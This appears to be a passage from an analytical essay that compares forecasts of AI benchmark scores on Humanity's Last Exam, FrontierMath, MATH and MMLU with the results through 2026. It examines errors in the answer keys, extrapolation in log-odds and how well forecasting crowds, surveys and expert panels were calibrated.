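The results without tools fit the forecasters' rules better. Manifold's market named Scale AI's leaderboard as its main source, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that this leaderboard excludes tools. Counting only those results, AI scores passed 25% but not 50%. Traders had given passing 50% a 55% chance, for a Brier score of 0.30. The Brier score would have been 0.20 if a score just above 50% with tools had counted.

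But the market's rules also allowed "other credible sources" and did not cover tools, so a trader could have argued for the higher result. The Metaculus question was about the "full" exam, which rules out text-only scores but leaves open whether a model may use a search engine. Without tools, the answer is about 38%.

Giving a model a search tool changes what the exam measures. The organizers removed questions that a model could easily look up, but the exam is public, so the tool might find a page that prints the answer. Having the questions in public can also affect the scores of models tested without tools. The *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately because their developers had access to the questions.

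The forecasts look less bad given how uncertain they were. If we spread Manifold's probabilities evenly between its thresholds, the 38.3% score falls at about the 27th percentile of the forecast, which is an ordinary miss. The earlier Metaculus forecast did worse, because its 25th percentile was 50.6%, slightly above even the score with tools.

For comparison, a forecaster in late March 2025 could have extrapolated from o1's score from December 2024, which Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives as 8.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.8%. A straight line in percentage points through these scores gives 50% for December 2025, which is 12 points too high. A straight line in log-odds gives 80%, more than 40 points too high. Predicting no change from 18.8% would have been 19 or 20 points too low. Manifold's traders were therefore more accurate than the no-change and log-odds predictions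 but less accurate than the straight line in percentage points, while the earlier Metaculus forecast was less accurate than even the no-change prediction.

By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4%, according to Live Science, so the organizers' forecast of 50% was early by months rather than years.

### Wrong answers in the key

Some models lost marks for correct answers. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). It had checked 321 text-only questions with an AI research agent and human experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of these answers and supported about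 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which only a few atoms have ever existed. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not count as terrestrial matter in published work.

Ríos traces the errors to how the organizers selected questions. A question with a wrong official answer passes the filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to have failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty ones, but Phan and colleagues say that reviewers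 did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The organizers replied in a revised version of their paper. They had run two audits of 300 questions each, correcting or removing weak questions after the first. They estimated from the second that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18% disagreement. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, that figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's.

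They also argued that some questions are hard for outsiders to check. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer, which the others had missed. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, and some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. This is a fair defense of individual questions, but it matters little to a forecaster why an able model's answer might differ from the key, because the model loses the mark either way.

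*HLE-Verified* went through all 2,500 questions. Its reviewers confirmed 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100%, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. The reviewers corrected it to exactly 100%, as the theory implies.

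Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in these tests, with 40.4% on the original text questions and 48.2% after the corrections. A forecast of 50% would have been about 10 points too high on the original exam and 2 points too high on the corrected one. The corrections call for some caution because the reviewers used answers from leading models as supporting evidence, which could have tilted some repairs towards the models' usual answers. The reviewers also work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in the comparison, although the Qwen model with full results gained no more than most of the other models.

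### How high a perfect model could score

The count of 1,143 repairs overstates the problem, because many changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores. The share of questions with a repaired problem or answer can be estimated from the published results. If scores on all other questions stayed the same, a model's gain on the whole exam equals its gain on these questions multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on these questions and 9.95 points overall, so their share is 9.95 / 38.0 = 26%. Results for four other models give the same figure.

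A perfect model would get the other 74% right, plus some of the faulty questions, since some repairs only fixed notation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on the faulty questions before the repairs and 50% after, so its score on the original versions was about 40% of its score on the repaired ones. At the same ratio, a perfect model would score 74 + 0.4 × 26 = 84% on the original exam. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 8% to 47%, which implies a ceiling of 78%.

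The organizers' own estimate of 15.4% disagreement suggests a similar ceiling of about 85%, if the experts were always right. The true ceiling could be lower, because the calculation from *HLE-Verified* treats all 689 uncertain questions as sound. Live Science's figure of about 90% for human experts in their own fields is hard to reconcile with so many disputed answers.

A model that had memorized the official answers could score above the ceiling, so a result of 95% on the original exam would be a sign of contamination.

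### Extending the trend to October 2026

The best score rose from 8.3% in December 2024 to 38.3% in November 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise from −2.402 to −0.477, or 1.925 in 11 months. A forecaster in late 2025 who assumed the same rise over the next 11 months would have predicted log-odds of 1.449, or a score of 81%, in October 2026.

Artificial Analysis measured the best score without tools that month at about 61%, so the forecast was 20 points too high. The table shows how other choices would have done. The March 2025 score is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.8%.

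| Method | Forecast for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change from November 2025 | 38% |
| Straight line in percentage points from December 2024 | 68% |
| Log-odds from December 2024 | 81% |
| Log-odds from December 2024, 85% ceiling | 73% |
| Log-odds from March 2025 | 71% |
| Log-odds from March 2025, 85% ceiling | 66% |
| **Best score without tools** | **about 61%** |

Starting in March 2025 improves the forecast because o1 was used to filter the questions, which made its score artificially low, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was not. Allowing for errors in the answer key improves the forecast by a similar amount. With both changes, the forecast is only about 5 points too high, but these adjustments are much easier to choose after seeing the result. FutureHouse's audit was already public in November 2025, so a careful forecaster could have lowered the ceiling, though not with confidence in a particular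 figure.

Random variation in o1's score, the first one, is not a good explanation for why the forecast was too high. The score's margin of error was about 1.1 points, which would move the 81% forecast only to between 79% and 83%.

The sources in this comparison used different test conditions. The scores for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro include image questions, while the 38.3% comes from the text section of the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses only the 2,158 text questions, with one attempt at each. Scale AI's leaderboard uses all 2,500 questions, and its top score in autumn 2026 was 54.8% (± 1.9 points). The log-odds forecast was 26 points too high against that score, and it was also too high against the other sources, though by different amounts.

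On MMLU, the same kind of curve erred in the opposite direction, predicting scores 4 to 8 points too low. MMLU's makers had not removed questions that a particular set of models could answer, so its early scores were a more reliable starting point for forecasts.

### HLE-Diamond and HLE-Rolling

HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question subset that Artificial Analysis now uses, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. It counts for 10% of the firm's main index.

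A trend from the full exam may not carry over to HLE-Diamond, because the subset may have a different mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 70% of reasoning questions and 50% of knowledge questions correctly. It scores 60% on an exam split evenly between them, but 64% on one where 70% of the questions test reasoning. Scores on the subset are also less precise because it has fewer questions. At a score of 60%, the margin of error is about 3 points on 1,000 questions and 2 points on 2,158, so a 2-point lead on HLE-Diamond is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

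On 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released an update of HLE-Rolling, the organizers' own version of the exam, which is revised in response to feedback. According to Scale Labs, it corrects errors and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrections should raise scores and harder questions should lower them, so the net effect is hard to predict, and the best score could fall when a leaderboard changes versions.

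The stated purpose of HLE-Rolling is to give researchers something to move to once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original exam. If that ceiling is about 80% to 85%, a best score of 61% leaves about 19 to 24 points of room for improvement, rather than the 39 points between 61% and a perfect score.

### Forecasts for December 2026

In autumn 2026, only one model on Scale AI's leaderboard scored above 50%. The next three, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, scored between 46% and 47%. On Artificial Analysis' test, several entries had passed 50% before the best score reached 61%. Claude Fable 5 led at one point with 55.5%, followed by two settings of Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% and 54.4%. The Fable 5 entry used Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Anyone writing a forecasting question about the best score of a single model would have to specify whether such a combination counts.

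Good Judgment Open's question closes on 18 December 2026, using the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. An early forecast, from when the best score there was still 38.3%, gave these probabilities:

| Best score on 18 December 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 0% |
| 50% to just under 55% | 34% |
| 55% to just under 65% | 45% |
| 65% to just under 75% | 21% |
| 75% or more | 0% |

The median is about 59%. Probably very few people had forecast by then, because a day earlier each of the question's seven ranges had a probability of 14.29%. Assigning zero probability to the three ranges below 50% is also too confident, because it means being certain that the best score will rise by at least 11.7 points in ten months.

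The top scores on the other two leaderboards fall in different ranges, with Scale AI's 54.8% just below 55% and Artificial Analysis' 61% well above it. This question names one dashboard and one column, which avoids the dispute over tools that affected the forecasts for 2025. It could still be hard to resolve if the dashboard switches to HLE-Rolling before the closing date.

From 38.3% in November 2025 to 61% in October 2026, the log-odds rose by about 0.084 a month, less than half the rate of the previous 11 months. Extending this slower trend by two months gives a rough forecast of 65% for the best score, on the boundary between two of the ranges. The calculation mixes two sources, so it could easily be off by several points.

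Old scores can also distort how people read a forecast. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* describes a prediction market whose price rose from 79% to 87%, and takes this as a bet on extremely rapid progress because models scored only 3% to 13%, but those scores are from early 2025. Anyone who started from them would think a forecast of 50% for the end of 2026 was bold, although Gemini 3 Deep Think came within 2 points of it in February 2026.

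## FrontierMath: one good year, then a large miss

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Respondents to one survey predicted the best score at the end of 2025 almost exactly. In mid-2025, a panel of experts forecast how far scores would rise by 2030, but AI went on to progress much faster than they expected.

### Research-level problems with exam-style answers

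More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first 300 problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems unpublished and sorts them by difficulty. Tier 1 is at about the level of an olympiad or an advanced undergraduate course, Tier 2 needs graduate-level knowledge, and Tier 3 needs a specialist in the field. Half of the original problems were in Tier 2, with a quarter each in Tiers 1 and 3. In 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems. For most of these, a professor or postdoc did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a single question.

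The model can run Python while it works and submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or a formula. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The problem writers tried to keep the chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics below 1%.

These rules make FrontierMath closer to an exam than to research. Somebody already knows the answer to every problem, and the model doesn't have to write a proof, so it can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved, said that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, though the successful solution was close to his own.

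Other tests are more like research. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave AI systems ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own work, and referees reviewed the solutions. Epoch AI has a separate collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI settled one of them, a conjecture from a 2019 paper. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham presents 68 open problems from the list associated with mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in the formal language Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 but solved only two of these 68.

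### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what AI would achieve in 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The survey covered FrontierMath and four benchmarks of practical work. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's review of the survey.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
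|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's reference score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a point, while the forecasts for the other three percentage scores were off by 7 to 20 points. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

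Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of the 132 valid intervals contained the result. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, which suggests good calibration, though five results from one year are limited evidence.

AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and the social network X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

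Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher FrontierMath scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate across the five benchmarks. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later (higher is better). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about human-level AI from the survey's success. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, suggests in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same argument would support their dates too.

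### Forecasts before and after o3

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of roughly 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The survey's organizers added a score of 24% for o3 to the background information, but marked it as unconfirmed because they did not know how much the run had cost.

People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast of roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual result. o3 passed that figure before the forecast year began. People who answered afterwards had a median of roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. The accurate 40% came from combining these two groups, whose errors were in opposite directions.

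How well the errors canceled depended on how many people answered at each stage. AI Futures Project counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after it. Suppose the split on the FrontierMath question was similar and nearly all the early forecasts were below 40%. Then about a quarter of the later forecasts fell below the overall median, since (206.5 − 138) / 275 = 25%. The median would have been about 30 points too low if the survey had closed before the announcement, and about 10 points too high if it had opened afterwards.

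The later group also had a misleading starting point. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the question resolved using Epoch AI's, in which o3 scored at most about 18.7%. Those scores differ by 0.32 in log-odds. Lowering the later group's median by the same amount gives 43%, so most of its error could have come from the switch from OpenAI's tests to Epoch AI's.

Forecasters on Metaculus did worse. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters in early 2025, with the middle half of the forecast between 52.0% and 78.5%. The median was 25 points too high, and the result fell below that range. The estimate later dropped to 42.4%, with 22 forecasters, but by then some of them may have seen much of the year's progress.

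Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected too much. In May 2025 he predicted a score clearly above 50%, and he considered 75% reasonable because undergraduate and graduate problems made up three-quarters of the test. In hindsight, he thinks he reacted too strongly to o3 and relied too much on the difficulty tiers. The March 2025 scores of OpenAI's o3-mini support the second point. It solved 15.6% of Tier 1, 6.8% of Tier 2 and 5.8% of Tier 3, so it failed most of the easiest problems while solving a few of the hardest.

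### The expert panel's forecast for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel surveys 339 experts monthly, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

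In the first survey, the panel forecast the best score on Tiers 1–3 by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The background information listed 19% as the best score at the time, from OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025.

For the last date, the median expert predicted 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Across the panel's questions, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

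For the best score to rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030, its log-odds would have to increase by about 0.45 a year. Over the rest of 2025, they increased at about 1.5 a year. At that pace, the score would reach 75% around the end of 2026, four years earlier than the median expert expected.

AI passed 75% even sooner. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in mid-2026. By September the best score was 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

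Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, was on the panel. He says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and that he was more optimistic than most. If so, his 2026 forecast was already 62 points too low in September of that year, and typical forecasts for the same date were probably lower.

Todd may have misremembered the date of the first forecast. The question Murphy and colleagues published did not cover the end of 2026, and Google's Gemini 2.5 had already reached 29% in August 2025, the month he joined. If 32% was his answer for 1 January 2026, it was only about 9 points too low. Either way, his forecast for 2030 was much better than the median expert's.

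### Two versions of the test

The scores from 2025 and from mid-2026 come from different versions of FrontierMath. OpenAI found more errors in the problems than it expected, and Epoch AI began a review in which AI models flagged possible mistakes for mathematicians to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of these flags were probably right.

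Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June 2026. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | | 1 |
| April 2025 | 19% | | 1 |
| July 2025 | | about 5% | 1 |
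| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 19% | 1 |
| January 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | | 31% | 1 |
| Early 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 50% | 38% | 1 |
| June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 87% | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 97.6% | 2 |

The January score is from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the next row is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

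Todd doesn't say which tiers the 94% refers to, but it is almost certainly Tiers 1–3, because a single run on Tier 4 can't produce that score. Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public and don't count towards the score. Solving 38 of the other 41 gives 92.7%, and solving 39 gives 95.1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41.

Part of the rise from 50% to 87% came from the corrections. If a third of the problems in version 1 had wrong reference answers, a perfect model would have scored about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then mean it solved about 75% of the sound problems, or fewer if it got credit on any of the faulty ones.

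The change of version also affects how the panel's forecasts are settled. Under the rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will try to have models tested on the original set from April 2025. If that is no longer possible, the institute can settle the question by its own judgment. The experts' median forecast of 75% by 2030 was much too low as a forecast of mathematical ability, since AI has passed 90% on the corrected problems. But it will turn out to be too high if the question is settled on the original set and that set has a ceiling of 67%.

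Few forecasters seem to have expected so many errors. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved no. Among other considerations, its page listed an error rate of "probably 10%". A score above 85% would have been possible at that rate, but practically impossible at an error rate of one-third.

OpenAI's access to the problems is another complication. The company funded FrontierMath and has all 290 of the private version 1 problems in Tiers 1–3, along with the solutions to 237. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, the model scored 25% on those 28 and 55% on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 did well even though Anthropic did not have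 this access, which is further evidence that a model did not need it.

### Why the one-year forecast did better

Misjudging the pace of progress led to larger errors in longer-range forecasts. The experts' median for 2030 implied less than a third of the pace that followed in 2025. Starting from 19% in April, a forecaster assuming that slower pace would have predicted about 24% for the end of 2025, 17 points too low. For September 2026, the same assumption gives 31%, more than 60 points below the actual score on version 2.

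The two groups also had different evidence about how fast scores were rising. Most survey respondents had just seen the best reported score jump from 2% to 24%. Half a year later, the panel saw a best score of 19%, because its background information gave results from Epoch AI's tests instead of OpenAI's. Panelists who remembered the o3 announcement could have concluded that progress had stalled.

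Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier rate, and he often chose a forecast halfway between the two. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12%, also two points, is only 0.20. Forecasters who think in percentage points will underestimate the progress behind small early gains. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

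The choice of participants probably explains less. AI Digest's readers expected unusually fast progress, which may have helped them, but within the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI later did slightly better. The Metaculus forecasts for 2025 were far too high, while Todd, who had argued that AI might match human abilities by 2030, underestimated how soon AI would master the test. So general optimism about AI did not reliably lead to a good forecast of this score.

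Luck played a large part in the survey's success. The two groups' errors canceled out, and faulty problems lowered the actual score. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, the best score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, is equivalent to about 61% on the valid problems. On a corrected test, the median forecast of 40% would have been about 21 points too low, and even the forecast from the group that answered after o3 would have been 10 points too low.

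Extending the rise in log-odds from April to December 2025 by another eight and a half months gives a forecast of 67% for mid-September 2026, 27 points below the actual 94%. About a third of the problems were faulty, which implies a ceiling of 67% on the earlier scores. Rescaling the two earlier scores to allow for that ceiling raises the forecast to 86% on the corrected test, only 8 points too low. Forecasters could not have made this correction at the end of 2025, because nobody knew then that so many problems were faulty.

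Some warnings about FrontierMath's difficulty included no probabilities but were clearly too pessimistic about AI. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of the original problems might resist AI for several years. When Epoch AI added Tier 4, it wrote that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades. Within 14 months, by 12 September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared it saturated.

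### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It again covers benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion, and adds a question on how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift). Its respondents had seen a full year of reasoning models, whereas a third of the first survey's forecasters had answered before o3. A second accurate median would be better evidence of skill, especially if early and late respondents both came close to the actual results.

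The expert panel's forecasts for 2026 on similar tests have mostly been too low so far. In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark taken from programming contests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and Todd predicted 23%. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

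Todd did better on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The measure estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that length in April. Todd forecast six hours, which still looked on track in October.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated AI on problems without known answers. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, only one of which mathematicians had solved at the time. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering FrontierMath questions and finding new ideas. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in Tier 4. According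 to Todd, AI also seems to have solved one of the prize problems that month, though formal validation could take several years.

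## What the cases show together: size and direction of errors

Forecasts were far too low for MATH in 2022, too high for Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and almost exactly right for FrontierMath the same year. Errors in percentage points are hard to compare across tests, because a five-point error matters much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. The combined table therefore gives each error in log-odds as well.

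### The combined table

In the first row, the Hypermind crowd predicted in 2021 that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%. The result was 50.3%, so the forecast was 37.6 points too low. The crowd expected about one right answer for every seven wrong ones, but the model got about half the answers right. In log-odds, the forecast was ln(12.7/87.3) = −1.93 and the result was ln(50.3/49.7) = 0.01, so the error was −1.94. If a forecast of 90% had the same error in log-odds, the result would be 98.4%, only about 8 points higher.

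A minus sign means that the forecast was too low. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Forecasters | Horizon | Best score when forecast | Median | Result | Error (points) | Error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 | −37.6 | −1.94 |
| MATH | Hypermind, 2021 | 22 months | 6.9 | 21 | 69.6 | −48.6 | −2.15 |
| MATH | Hypermind, 2021 | 46 months | 6.9 | 52 | 94.8 | −42.8 | −2.82 |
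| MMLU | Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months | 44 | 57.1 | 67.5 | −10.4 | −0.45 |
| MATH | Hypermind, 2022 | 10 months | 50.3 | 64.1 | 69.6 | −5.5 | −0.25 |
| MATH | Metaculus, 2022 | 11 months | 50.3 | 74 | 69.6 | +4.4 | +0.22 |
| MATH | Steinhardt, 2022 | 11 months | 50.3 | 73 | 69.6 | +3.4 | +0.17 |
| MATH | Metaculus, 2022 | 35 months | 50.3 | 88 | 94.8 | −6.8 | −0.91 |
| MMLU | Hypermind, 2022 | 10 months | 67.5 | 72.5 | 86.4 | −13.9 | −0.88 |
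| MMLU | Metaculus, 2022 | 11 months | 67.5 | 83 | 86.4 | −3.4 | −0.26 |
| MMLU | Steinhardt, 2022 | 11 months | 67.5 | 82 | 86.4 | −4.4 | −0.33 |
| QuALITY (hard part) | Metaculus | up to 3 years | – | 80.6 | 69.7 | +10.9 | +0.59 |
| FrontierMath | AI Digest survey | 12 months | 2, then 24 | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath | Metaculus, early 2025 | 11 months | 24 | 65.7 | 40.7 | +25.0 | +1.03 |
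| Humanity's Last Exam | Metaculus, 14 forecasters | up to 9 months | 18.8 | 64.6 | 38.3 | +26.3 | +1.08 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Manifold | 9 months | 18.8 | 53.8 | 38.3 | +15.5 | +0.63 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Manifold, early 2026 | 10 months | 31 | about 64 | 97.6 | −33 | −3.1 |

The results for Humanity's Last Exam are for models without tools, and the 94.8% for MATH dates from a few months before the deadline. The last row comes from Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, where traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. The market closes on 31 December 2026, and the error can only grow before then because the best score cannot fall. The market's rules allow an updated version of the test if its difficulty is comparable.

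### Horizon

Thirteen of the forecasts were made a year or less in advance. Eight were too low and five too high, and the typical miss was about 10 points in either direction. The average error was only −2.7 points, because large errors in opposite directions nearly canceled out.

These 13 forecasts cover only seven results, so the split is weak evidence about the direction of errors. For four results every forecast was too low, for one every forecast was too high, and for the other two some were too low and some too high. If both directions were equally likely, the forecasts would be too low for at least four of the five one-sided results 19% of the time.

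Longer-range forecasts tended more clearly to underestimate progress. Three of the four in the table were too low, two of them by more than 40 points, although all three concern MATH. Forecasts of dates show the same tendency. In Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, the median year was 2028 in December 2024 and 2026 by July 2025. AI passed 80% on the corrected version of FrontierMath in 2026.

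The expert panel was even further off on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in late 2025 expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Some caution is warranted because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that weaker models had together already solved three of the 15, so the real advance was smaller than the jump in the best score.

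### Starting score

The best score at the time of a forecast is a better guide to the size of the error than who made the forecast. Eight forecasts in the table were made when the best score was between 44% and 68%, and none missed by more than 14 points, even the one made three years ahead.

Forecasts made from lower starting scores erred in both directions. All three that started from MATH's 6.9% were too low by about 40 points or more. The FrontierMath survey's median was accurate, but it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. Forecasts that started between 18% and 31% include three that were far too high and the Tier 4 miss.

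The overshoots arose partly because forecasters overestimated the models and partly because they did not allow for wrong answer keys. After adjustment for the faulty questions, Metaculus' forecast for FrontierMath would have been only about 5 points too high, and Manifold's for Humanity's Last Exam about 6.

### Who forecast best

On academic tests, experts have usually expected more progress than superforecasters, and their forecasts have been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. For the three test scores, the probability is the chance of a result at least that high, so a well-calibrated group should average about 50% on them.

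No group in the combined table was consistently best. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very good for 2023 but bad for 2025. According to Metaculus, the crowd's median forecast for Humanity's Last Exam later fell to 51.9%, with 54 forecasters, but this was still almost 14 points too high.

Expecting fast progress in general did not guarantee accurate forecasts or prevent them. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting very rapid progress, placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey for 2025. The organization says all three did worst on questions where they had overestimated progress.

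### The Metaculus tournament

A larger set of questions helps guard against reading too much into MATH and MMLU. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

For each question, he calculated the percentile at which the result fell in the crowd's forecast when the question closed. Across all 69 questions, these percentiles showed no statistically significant departure from the even spread expected of calibrated forecasts.

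However, the direction of the errors varied by category. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain that. A general tendency to underestimate everything AI-related therefore does not explain the errors on benchmarks.

In the tournament, questions with more forecasters did not get better scores, perhaps because every question already had at least 25. Accuracy was no worse on questions with longer horizons, though most of the resolved questions had horizons of two years or less. The average log score was 0.70, barely better than the zero a forecaster would get by spreading probability evenly over the whole range. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17.

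Prieto found that when the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The forecasts were too narrow, and raising every median would have made these misses worse.

The tournament's benchmarks tested image recognition and language modeling, not exam questions. An earlier analysis, which Prieto cites, looked at 64 resolved AI questions in 2021 and found weak evidence of the opposite bias, expecting too much progress.

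### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd compared forecasts with events up to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. He ranked superforecasters and the public as furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that what these leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

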